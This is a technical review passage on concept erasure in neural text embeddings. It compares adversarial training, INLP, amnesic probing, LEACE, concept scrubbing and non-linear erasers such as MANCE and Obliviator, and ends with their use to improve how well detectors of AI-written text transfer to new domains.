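Elazar and Goldberg recovered race, gender (58.5% accuracy) and age (57.3%) from encoders whose adversaries had finished training at near-chance accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* describes a worse possibility, in which the classifier uses the concept even though no probe can detect it in the training data.

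Suppose a linear layer turns the profession and gender values into a single score, and the training data contain equal numbers of female nurses at (1, 1), male nurses at (3, −1), male surgeons at (−1, −1) and female surgeons at (−3, 1). A score based on profession alone separates nurses from surgeons with a margin of 1. If the layer instead adds the two values and divides by √2, all nurses score 1.41 and all surgeons score −1.41, so the margin is larger. Each score also belongs to equal numbers of women and men, so an adversary can't predict gender from it with more than 50% accuracy. But gender now counts as much as profession, and a male nurse at (1, −1), a combination missing from the training data, would score 0. This kind of failure would appear only on data with a different mix of cases.

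Kumar and colleagues proved that, under assumptions like those for the probe, there is a layer that uses the concept, has a larger task margin than the clean layer, and gives the adversary the same accuracy. Under further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, this layer also has a lower combined training loss than the clean layer. Training would then move away from the clean solution even if it started there.

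The experiments support this. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On the two tweet datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score. None of the adversary strengths that Kumar and colleagues tried brought the score to zero. When they started from clean classifiers for MultiNLI and for synthetic text with noisy labels, adversarial training made both depend on the concept. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem on synthetic text. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical.

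Correlated data also make an adversary's accuracy hard to interpret. On MultiNLI it levelled off near κ instead of 50%. This could happen if some information about negation remained, but also if training had removed negation completely, because the task features still predict it. Elazar and Goldberg had avoided this ambiguity by training and testing their probes on balanced data. In some of the datasets they built, men wrote 80% of the tweets with one task label and women wrote 80% of those with the other, so a probe trained and tested on data with that imbalance could have predicted gender well just by learning the task.

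### Amnesic probing

An accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses a concept, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to test for use by removing the concept. They erase it with INLP, pass the edited embeddings to the rest of the model and measure the model's accuracy on its main task. If accuracy drops, they infer that the model was using the concept.

They applied this to BERT, a model that predicts words, and tested six linguistic properties. Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet word prediction accuracy stayed at about 94% after this information was removed. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the size of the drop in word prediction accuracy.

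Elazar and colleagues added two controls because a projection might do harm for reasons other than removing the concept. One removes the same number of random directions, which should do less damage than removing the concept. The other gives the concept label back to the model as an extra input and retrains the last layer, which should restore the accuracy. They also warned that their probes might rely on features that merely correlate with the concept, and advised caution about causal conclusions.

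The accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers collapsed after INLP, so a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifiers had used negation, gender or race. The random control would do little to reveal this error, because INLP removed directions that mattered for the task and random directions would mostly miss them. Returning the concept label would help at a moderate κ, but this control is least informative when the correlation is strongest. At a κ of 0.95, the label alone would allow 95% accuracy on the task.

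Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with methods that compare group means instead of training a probe. They report these accuracies for word prediction, which was 94.1% before any removal:

| | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
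|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

INLP failed the random control on two of the three properties, and for these two it also changed the embeddings heavily. The average cosine similarity between original and edited embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.31 for grammatical relations and 0.37 for fine parts of speech. Mean projection and LEACE kept it at 0.80 or higher for every property, used between 12 and 45 directions, and passed the control every time. The apparent importance of a concept depends heavily on the method. Removing fine parts of speech lowered the score by 80 points with INLP but by 23 with LEACE. These figures come from single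 runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues saw similar results when they repeated some of them.

Passing the random control doesn't show that the model used the concept itself. A word largely determines its part of speech, so the task and concept overlap heavily, and even a precise edit may remove information about the word. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) addresses part of this problem by scoring how completely an edit changes the target concept and how little it affects other properties, then taking the harmonic mean of the two scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to newer methods, but it measures the effect on other properties through the predictions of a probe, which may itself depend on correlated features.

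### What retraining and group means repair

In the main INLP experiments, Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen. This is a harsh test because the old weights may no longer suit the edited embeddings, and a user who wants better transfer would normally refit the classifier. In an appendix, they retrained it after every projection on synthetic text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE. The damage was smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on all three when κ was above 0.8. Early stopping also remained risky because, on synthetic text at a κ of 0.8, changing the length still moved the predicted probability by about 10% at the point where accuracy first dropped. Freezing the classifier therefore caused part of the collapse, but refitting can't restore information that the projection has removed.

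Kumar and colleagues conjectured that any method based on a probe would fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE don't train a probe, so the max-margin argument doesn't apply to them. In the example with six kinds of biography, the difference between the women's and the men's averages points along (1, 7), much closer to the gender axis than the probe's (1, 1). It tilts slightly towards profession because two thirds of the women are nurses, compared with one third of the men. If we project out this direction, the old profession classifier still labels all six kinds correctly.

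The part of the criticism that concerns correlation survives. Suppose that an embedding contains no information about gender except through profession, as in a clean classifier. Let μₙ and μₛ be the average embeddings of nurses and surgeons, and let pᵥ and pₘ be the shares of women and men who are nurses. The difference between the women's and the men's averages is then

(pᵥ − pₘ)(μₙ − μₛ)

The difference between the two genders' averages points exactly along the difference between the two professions' averages. Any linear edit that makes the genders' averages equal therefore makes the professions' averages equal too, and no linear classifier can then predict profession with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any nonzero gap between pᵥ and pₘ, however small. Mean projection and LEACE would thus also fail the clean-classifier test, and mean projection would do so in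 a single step. Most embeddings contain some direct information about the concept, so the usual damage should lie between these two examples.

One remedy is to give each combination of profession and gender equal weight when computing the averages. In the six-kind example, the difference then points along the gender axis alone. In the clean embedding, the difference is zero, so there is nothing to remove. This remedy requires task labels and loses linear guardedness on the original data, where profession still helps to predict gender. Joint subspace estimation (Holstege et al., 2024) also uses task labels, but estimates the concept and task directions together.

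## Removing gender and parts of speech in one closed-form step

Mean projection moves the average embeddings of two groups to the same point. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) proves that linear classifiers cannot tell groups apart if and only if the groups have equal average embeddings, and gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. The formula needs only averages and covariances, so it doesn't require training a probe, and on BERT embeddings it was about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

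### Equal averages and linear guardedness

A loss function measures how far predictions are from the labels. Most common losses, including squared error and logistic loss, are convex, which means the average loss of several predictions is at least the loss of their average. Embeddings linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor w·z + b does better on average than the best constant prediction.

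To see why this comes down to group averages, let c be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of women and men. The covariance between embedding and concept is the vector

s = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so it is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

Suppose first that the mean representations of women and men, μ₁ and μ₀, are equal, and take any linear predictor. By convexity, its average loss on women is at least the loss of its average prediction for women. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at μ₁. The same holds for men and μ₀. Since μ₁ = μ₀, the predictor does no better than a constant equal to its prediction at that point.

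Now suppose the averages differ. The best constant prediction under the logistic loss gives everyone the same probability p of being a woman. If we let the prediction depend slightly on the embedding, through small weights w, the loss changes at the rate −s·w. Small weights that point along s therefore lower the loss, so the embeddings do not guard the concept. The argument is similar for more than two groups, except that each group has its own 0/1 variable and s becomes a matrix with one column per group.

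The guarantee applies to average loss on the data used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it doesn't automatically extend to unseen data. Even when the guarantee holds, a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

A linear edit that replaces z by Pz + b turns the covariance s into Ps. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when Ps = 0, which means that s lies in the kernel of P. This condition leaves the range open, and LEACE chooses the range that minimises the mean squared distance between original and edited embeddings. With m as the average embedding, it works as follows:

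1. Whiten: subtract m and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the embeddings' covariance matrix. Every direction now has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Project: the covariance with the concept is now Ws, so remove each embedding's component along Ws.
3. Unwhiten: undo the multiplication by W and add m back.

Whitening makes this the smallest possible edit. In the whitened space, only the component along Ws covaries with the concept, and it is uncorrelated with the components orthogonal to it. The edit has to remove that component, and changing any other would only add to the error. This reasoning applies to each coordinate of the original embedding separately, so the same edit is also the smallest when some coordinates are weighted more heavily than others.

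For a concept with two values, the three steps combine into one formula, in which A is the inverse of the covariance matrix:

r(z) = z − s · sᵀA(z − m) / (sᵀAs)

The vector As is, up to scale, the weight vector of the least-squares probe for the concept. LEACE moves each embedding along the difference between the group averages, by an amount set by the probe's score. In the earlier example, women's biographies average (1, 1) and men's average (−1, −1). The probe points along (4, 1), so LEACE subtracts (4z₁ + z₂)/5 from both coordinates. If the groups are equally large, the mean squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for mean projection, which subtracts (z₁ + z₂)/2 from both coordinates.

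LEACE changes the representation less than an orthogonal projection does because it uses the other features to reconstruct some of what the projection would discard. *LEACE* gives an example with two features. The first is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus the concept, which is also +1 or −1 at random. An orthogonal projection sets the second feature to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first feature, which is unrelated to the concept, a mean squared change of 1.

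If the concept labels are also available for new inputs, an even smaller edit is to subtract from each embedding the difference between its group's average and the overall average. The formula also works for numerical concepts, such as the depth of a syntax tree, but then the guarantee covers only squared error.

### A small edit that hurts transfer

The smallest edit that guards a concept need not be good for transfer. Suppose the concept c and the task label t are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree in 90% of the training data. Feature 1 of the embedding is c itself. Feature 2 is t plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5. An ideal edit would delete feature 1 and leave feature 2 alone.

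The covariance between c and t is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so s = (1, 0.8). The best linear probe for c uses only feature 1, which means that As = (1, 0), and sᵀAs = 1. LEACE therefore subtracts c from feature 1 and 0.8c from feature 2:

r(z) = (0, t + noise − 0.8c)

The edit removes the first feature, as intended. But the second feature, which previously depended on c only through t, now depends on c directly. When c and t agree, the second feature is 0.2t plus noise, and its sign matches t only 65.5% of the time. When they disagree, it is 1.8t plus noise, and its sign almost always matches t. The table compares logistic regression on the edited embeddings with two alternatives, using test data in which c and t are independent.

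| Embedding | Training distribution | Test distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Feature 1 dropped | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| After LEACE, refitted | 69.0% | 82.8% |

Without erasure, the classifier gives c a little weight, which lowers its accuracy on the test data by less than two points, whereas LEACE lowers it by thirteen. With LEACE, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.7% to 65.5%, and the worst groups are now those in which concept and label agree. Mean projection would lower accuracy by the same amount, since it has the same kernel as LEACE and leaves the same combination of the two features, up to scale.

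LEACE still guards the concept. Dropping only feature 1 would not have done so, because feature 2 follows t and alone predicts c with 88% accuracy. After LEACE, the remaining feature averages zero for both values of c. Its sign still predicts c correctly 59% of the time, which is compatible with guardedness because the feature is much further from zero in the rarer cases where the guess is wrong. If we weight all four combinations of c and t equally when computing the averages and covariances, s becomes (1, 0), and LEACE drops only feature 1.

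### Gender in the biographies

On BERT embeddings of the biographies, LEACE reduced a linear gender probe to chance by removing a single direction. *LEACE* also reports the effect on profession prediction:

| | Profession accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

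Before refitting, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier then undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, while raising accuracy by less than one point. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to improve transfer, because the classifier is usually refit after erasure.

Conditional leakage is a likely reason, as it was for the gap that remained after RLACE. Pont and Garth tested this by fitting a separate gender probe for each profession. Most of the erasure methods they compared left a lot of gender information within professions, even though a linear probe trained on all professions together found little.

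### Erasing a concept at every layer

Editing the last layer is enough to hide a concept from the classifier that follows, but testing whether a language model uses parts of speech requires editing earlier layers. *LEACE* first repeated amnesic probing on BERT, erasing 18 coarse parts of speech from one layer at a time. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a probe above the majority baseline. The layers where parts of speech seemed to matter most also depended on the method. INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

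If a researcher edits only one layer, later layers may rebuild the concept from whatever non-linear traces remain. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer:

1. Run the data through the model up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the embeddings there.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited embeddings on to the next layer.
3. Fit LEACE to what arrives at that layer, and continue in this way to the end.

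The order matters because each edit changes the input to all later layers. Edits fitted to the unedited model and applied all at once might miss part of the concept. Oblique projections can also lengthen embeddings, and in some models repeated edits made them grow without limit. Mixing LEACE with just enough of an orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising solved this problem. Both projections map s to zero, so any mixture of them does too.

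The experiment used two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. The edits were fitted on about 4.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) and tested on the same number. An automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech. The table gives the number of bits each model needs per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an orthogonal projection with the same kernel as LEACE.

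| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. The comparison with SAL shows how much the range of a projection matters when the rest of the network keeps its old weights. But LEACE probably exaggerates the reliance too. After the edits, both Pythia models in the table predicted tokens worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Losing parts of speech alone can't explain that, so the edits must have disrupted other things in the later layers.

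### Scrubbing syntax from a model that has to generalise

*LEACE* called for tests on narrower concepts than parts of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran one under a distribution shift in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They studied compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences, either to translate them into Japanese or to convert them into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "broke a cup on the table". In the new sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects or subjects.

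The models were at least 99.8% accurate on familiar structures. In translation, accuracy was 47.0% for the new indirect objects and 0.0% for the new subjects. Kumon and Yanaka then trained a mask that switches off some of the model's weights, to find a subnetwork that generalised better. The masked models reached 91.4% on indirect objects and 57.0% on subjects. For logical formulas, the masks raised accuracy from 55.3% to 91.2% on indirect objects, but only from 0.1% to 12.4% on subjects. Because they trained the masks on sentences with the new structures, these gains show what the network contains rather than how well it would perform without that training.

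When Kumon and Yanaka scrubbed all information about where phrases begin and end, the masked models' accuracy fell to almost zero. But when they scrubbed only the boundaries of modified indirect objects, accuracy on sentences with those objects fell much less. They concluded that the subnetwork partly relies on a shortcut that doesn't use sentence structure.

One edit, scrubbing the phrase boundaries of modified direct objects, improved generalisation by considerably raising accuracy on modified subjects, especially for logical formulas. Kumon and Yanaka attribute this to the subnetwork having overfitted to direct objects, the only place where such phrases occurred in training. This is close to the ideal case for erasure because the concept is a pattern specific to the training data and isn't needed for the new sentences. However, the starting accuracy was low, and the masks had already been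 trained on the new structures.

The researchers checked for side effects by using a linear classifier on the encoder's last layer to translate individual words, which doesn't require syntax. Scrubbing phrase boundaries lowered the share of sentences with every content word translated correctly from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full model and from 88.0% to 81.2% in the subnetwork for subjects, so the edit was not perfectly selective.

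### When a guarded concept leaks through a classifier

Linear guardedness also limits what a classifier's output can reveal about the concept, but only for tasks with two labels. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this in their work on log-linear guardedness, which is guardedness against classifiers that turn linear scores into probabilities, such as logistic regression. Suppose someone sees only whether a classifier predicted "nurse" or "surgeon" and tries to guess the person's gender. They can guess one gender for "nurse" and the other for "surgeon", swap the two, or always guess the same gender. Each of these strategies is itself a linear classifier of gender on the embeddings, so if no such classifier beats chance, seeing the prediction doesn't help. The formal theorem covers classifiers simplified to output only two levels of confidence.

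With more than two labels, the guesser can group the answers in ways that no single flat boundary could, as in the earlier example with a cluster in each quadrant. The result matters for the choice of task because detecting AI-written text and telling landbirds from waterbirds each require two labels, while the biographies have 28.

Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that a small improvement in loss can accompany a large improvement in accuracy. A classifier that always gives the correct gender a probability just above one half is never wrong, but its logistic loss is almost as high as guessing would give. An edit that leaves a tiny difference between the group averages could in principle still let a classifier predict the concept perfectly. They therefore define a second version of guardedness in terms of accuracy, and their limit on how differently a two-label classifier can treat men and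 women relies on that version.

### What non-linear probes recover

Making the groups' averages equal leaves every other difference between them in place. In the two-feature example, a linear probe predicts c with 59% accuracy after LEACE. A probe with several cut-offs reaches about 66%, because it can also use the fact that values beyond about 1.3 in either direction usually come from cases where c and t disagree.

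Real embeddings retain more information about a concept after linear erasure. Avitan erased gender, response safety, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) from 13 language models. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the erased concept about 18 points better than the majority baseline on average. The results differed greatly between concepts, and linear erasure alone removed sycophancy completely.

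Early non-linear erasers applied a linear method after a kernel mapping, which turns each embedding into a much longer list of non-linear features. This protects only against probes that are linear in those features. *LEACE* notes that erasure fitted with one kernel generalises poorly to others, and conjectures that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could hold the concept in encrypted form.

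Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for full statistical independence between the embedding and the concept. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the concept. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original embedding high. It then rearranges the output to make useful information easier to find, and repeats both steps. If task labels are available, it can use them to preserve information relevant to the task.

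On BERT embeddings, Obliviator reduced accuracy in predicting the erased concept to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points higher. Akbari and colleagues recorded accuracy on the main task after every round, which shows how much it changes with each further reduction in leakage. With task labels, removing race from tweets only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting sentiment or mentions. Removing gender from biographies reduced main-task accuracy more, except with embeddings from DeepSeek, a larger language model.

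### MANCE and the price of a non-linear edit

Avitan attributes much of the damage to edits that push embeddings into regions where no real input would lie. The proposed remedy, MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure, July 2026), assumes that natural embeddings cluster around a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and tries to keep every edit on that surface. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then projects out the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. After that, it runs 60 rounds of small edits:

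1. Train a neural probe for the concept, with a new one every eight rounds, and compute for each embedding the direction that changes the probe's output fastest.
2. Find the embedding's nearest neighbours among the unedited embeddings and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these local directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
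4. Reduce the embedding's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

Avitan compares methods at equal damage, measured as the drop in accuracy on a related property that should survive, such as profession when the target is gender. The table shows how far a new neural probe remained above the majority baseline, averaged over the settings in which the method stayed within the damage limit. There were 39 settings, one for each combination of model and concept.

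| Method | Leakage, damage up to 1 point | Settings within limit | Leakage, damage up to 3 points | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.8 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 | 20 | 9.8 | 30 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 37 |

The constraint appears to matter, since the version without it leaked more and stayed within the limit less often. Gender was the hardest concept. MANCE++ brought the gender probe to chance for 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could drop by up to one point, and for 12 when it could drop by up to five. Obliviator did so for none at either limit.

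These figures are probably somewhat too favourable. For methods that work in rounds, Avitan used the test data to choose the best round, which favours methods with many rounds. The probe that measured leakage was also smaller and less trained than the one MANCE trains against. In another comparison by Avitan, Obliviator is within the one-point limit in only 13 settings instead of 39, so its rank is uncertain. MANCE is also slow. It took about eight minutes on one dataset where LEACE took four seconds, and it must search for the neighbours of each new input.

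In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) introduce a newer, simpler method. They train an encoder to compress the embedding and a decoder to rebuild it from the compressed version and the concept label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty discourages the encoder from including it. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, this left gender accuracy at about 56%, roughly chance, and profession accuracy at about 74%. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was only 56% to 61% at the same level of leakage. They did not compare their method with MANCE.

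They prove that the encoder keeps everything except the concept if the decoder rebuilds the embedding perfectly and the encoder's output is independent of the concept. The proof assumes that the rest of the embedding's content is itself independent of the concept. A spurious correlation violates this assumption, so any method that achieves full independence must lose some of that content. In the two-feature example, any classifier whose input is independent of c must predict t = +1 equally often for both values of c. The true shares are 90% and 10%, so the classifier's accuracy on the training distribution can't exceed 60%, which is below the 69% that LEACE leaves.

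Akbari and colleagues found that, on tweets, Obliviator lost more sentiment accuracy for the same reduction in leakage when they tied race more closely to sentiment in the data. Few of these experiments measure anything like transfer, but Pont and Garth report worst-group accuracy for KRaM, another kernel-based eraser. On several datasets, non-linear probes recovered less of the erased concept after KRaM than after the linear methods, but KRaM's worst-group accuracy was often lower.

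## Removing syntax and vocabulary from detectors of AI-written text

Kuznetsov and colleagues used LEACE to remove linguistic concepts from the embeddings used by a detector of AI-written text, then tested the detector on topics and generators missing from its training data. Removing the most helpful of the ten concepts they tried raised average accuracy by 2.1 points across topics and by 0.3 across generators. Switching off attention heads and deleting embedding coordinates produced the larger gains reported in their abstract, up to 9 and 14 points, but they used labelled data from the test domains to choose which heads and coordinates to remove.

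### Where the detector fails

Kuznetsov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish human-written from AI-written texts using embeddings from RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. RoBERTa computes 768 numbers for every token, and averaging them over the tokens gives one embedding per text. In each experiment, they edited the embeddings and refit the logistic regression, without retraining RoBERTa.

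Their main dataset comes from SemEval-2024, a language-processing competition. The human texts cover five domains: Wikipedia, Reddit, the how-to site WikiHow, peer reviews from PeerRead, and scientific writing from arXiv. Five generators (GPT-3.5, davinci-003, Cohere, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz) produced the machine-written texts, with 3,000 samples for each combination of domain and generator. To test transfer across domains, the researchers pooled the generators and trained on one domain at a time. To test transfer across generators, they pooled the domains and trained on one generator at a time. A second dataset, GPT-3D, pairs three domains (Wikipedia, Reddit and StackExchange) with two generators (davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o). Here they trained each detector on one of the six combinations and tested it on the other five.

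Detectors made almost no mistakes on the domain they were trained on, but their accuracy on other domains depended heavily on which two domains were paired. A detector trained on Reddit was 91% accurate on PeerRead, while one trained on arXiv was 54% accurate on WikiHow, barely better than guessing. BLOOMz, which writes very short sentences full of exclamation and question marks, was the hardest generator to transfer to or from.

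Overall accuracy averaged 73.0% in the domain test and 82.8% in the generator test. These averages probably include the five near-perfect scores from training and testing on the same domain or generator, because the paper's separate transfer figures for each domain and generator average only 66.4% and 78.8%. If so, the gains on transfers alone are about a quarter larger than those reported below.

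On GPT-3D, some detectors did worse than guessing, which means they had learned a cue whose relationship to AI authorship is reversed in the new data. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that one such cue is a text's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its token embeddings vary. This dimension is lower for davinci-003 than for human writers but higher for GPT-4o, so a detector that learned the cue from davinci-003 would rate GPT-4o's text as more human than human writing.

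### Ten concepts from a separate set of sentences

Detection datasets don't label syntax, so Kuznetsov and colleagues used labelled sentences from earlier work. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) has ten probing tasks that test which simple linguistic features sentence embeddings contain. Each task is a collection of sentences labelled for one feature. Kuznetsov and colleagues fitted LEACE to these sentences, applied the resulting edit to the embedding of every text in the detection data, and trained the detector on the edited embeddings.

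The edit is fitted on separate probing sentences that have no human-or-AI label, so it avoids the correlation between concept and task that damaged Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers. It can still remove useful information if human and AI texts differ along the erased directions.

The drawback is that LEACE guarantees linear guardedness only on the probing sentences. Each of those has a single value for a property such as tree depth, while a detection text usually contains many sentences. RoBERTa's embedding of a token depends on the surrounding text, so a long passage may encode syntax along somewhat different directions than an isolated sentence does. Averaging over several sentences should not itself cause a problem, because the edit is linear, and editing the average of several embeddings gives the same result as averaging the edited embeddings. The detection texts have no syntax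 labels, so this can't be checked directly with a probe.

The table gives the results on SemEval. The last column shows the largest loss and the largest gain, in percentage points, among individual pairs of domains.

| Erased concept | What the label records | Domain test | Generator test | Range over domain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.0% | 82.8% | |
| Top constituents (TopConst) | Top level of the syntax tree, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase | 75.1% | 83.1% | −1.8 to +12.6 |
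| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 74.1% | 83.0% | −8.5 to +11.0 |
| Tree depth | Depth of the syntax tree | 73.9% | 83.0% | −1.4 to +12.1 |
| Sentence length | Length of the sentence | 73.0% | 82.6% | −3.0 to +4.1 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | 73.0% | 82.2% | −6.8 to +6.4 |
| Odd word out | Whether a random word replaces the original one | 72.9% | 82.1% | −3.8 to +6.8 |
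| Object number | Singular or plural object | 72.9% | 83.0% | −1.5 to +0.9 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | 72.8% | 82.9% | −1.6 to +0.4 |
| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 72.7% | 82.8% | −1.6 to +0.4 |
| Clause inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | 72.1% | 82.1% | −3.7 to +1.1 |

Erasing either of the two concepts that describe a sentence's overall structure, TopConst and tree depth, helped on new domains and did little harm on any pair of training and test domains. It helped most when the detector had trained on Wikipedia or arXiv. Erasing tense or grammatical number made almost no difference. Erasing any of the three error-related concepts (bigram shift, odd word out and clause inversion) lowered accuracy in the generator test by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that a robust detector needs to recognise whether a sentence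 is well formed.

Word content was less predictable. Erasing it raised accuracy by up to 11 points on one pair of domains and lowered it by 8.5 on another. The researchers single out transfer from WikiHow to arXiv as the exception to the general improvement and suggest that the two share vocabulary because both contain many lists and step-by-step sequences. If they are right, the words that mislead a detector in most new domains are useful in that one. (The paper's text says that erasing word content helped most across domains, but its averages put TopConst a point higher.)

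On GPT-3D, erasing TopConst raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.7% across domains, from 71.0% to 71.4% across generators, and from 70.1% to 73.1% over all shifts. Erasing tree depth helped more across generators, raising accuracy to 73.3%.

### How strong the evidence is

Kuznetsov and colleagues erased each of ten concepts and compared accuracy on the new domains, so the 2.1-point gain from erasing TopConst is the best of ten results on the test data. The detector's own training domain would not have identified TopConst as the concept to erase. Averaged over all ten concepts, accuracy rose by 0.25 points across domains and fell by 0.12 across generators. It would be fairer to choose the concept using some domains and measure the gain on others. Erasing TopConst also helped on GPT-3D, but this is only a partial check because GPT-3D shares Wikipedia, Reddit and davinci-003 with SemEval.

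The paper also gives confidence intervals for some of the changes on SemEval. For TopConst, the interval is 0.55 to 4.10 points across domains and −0.06 to 0.7 across generators. For tree depth, both intervals include zero. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, the TopConst result across domains has a p-value of about 0.01, or about 0.1 after the usual correction for testing ten concepts. Even that may be too low, because the 20 transfers reuse the same five training sets and five test sets and so are not independent.

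It is also unclear whether the gain has anything to do with syntax. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not compare their edits with the removal of equally many random directions, a control that mattered a good deal in the earlier experiments on word vectors and amnesic probing. It would be especially useful here because the edits differ in size. Tense, number and the three error concepts each have two values, so LEACE removes one direction for each. The three concepts whose removal helped on new domains all have more than two values and take more directions to remove. Size may explain part of the gain, but it can't fully explain it, because sentence length also has several values and removing it didn't help.

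Erasing word content exactly could leave nothing to classify, because the average embeddings for 1,000 different words can differ in up to 999 independent directions, and the embedding has only 768 dimensions. The detector kept working, so the edit presumably removed only the strongest directions.

The edit may instead help because it removes directions in which embeddings vary a lot, whatever those directions encode. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), which uses LEACE to remove source and language from document embeddings, found larger gains when the erased concept lay along such directions. But Kuznetsov and colleagues also removed high-variance directions without reference to any concept. Removing the direction with the most variance made little difference, and removing the top quarter hurt performance. Variance alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the TopConst result.

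Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, studied a related problem, the tendency of detectors to flag formal human writing as machine-written. Removing a set of directions associated with formality worked no better than removing random directions. This shows that a plausible linguistic label on a subspace is weak evidence that the label explains the effect of removing it, though it doesn't show that removing random directions would work as well as removing TopConst.

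### Removing attention heads and coordinates

Kuznetsov and colleagues also removed parts of the embedding without choosing a specific concept to erase. Each of RoBERTa's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Each head adds its output to a running total that becomes the embedding, so replacing that output with zeros removes the head's contribution and slightly changes what later layers compute.

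Switching off every head in the first layer raised accuracy in the SemEval domain test to 76.0%, more than any concept erasure did, but the change for individual pairs of domains ranged from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 18.9. Switching off the fourth layer gave steadier results, with accuracy of 74.6% across domains and 83.7% across generators. It was the only edit whose reported intervals for the change in accuracy were above zero on both tests. Choosing among 12 layers raises the same problem as choosing among ten concepts.

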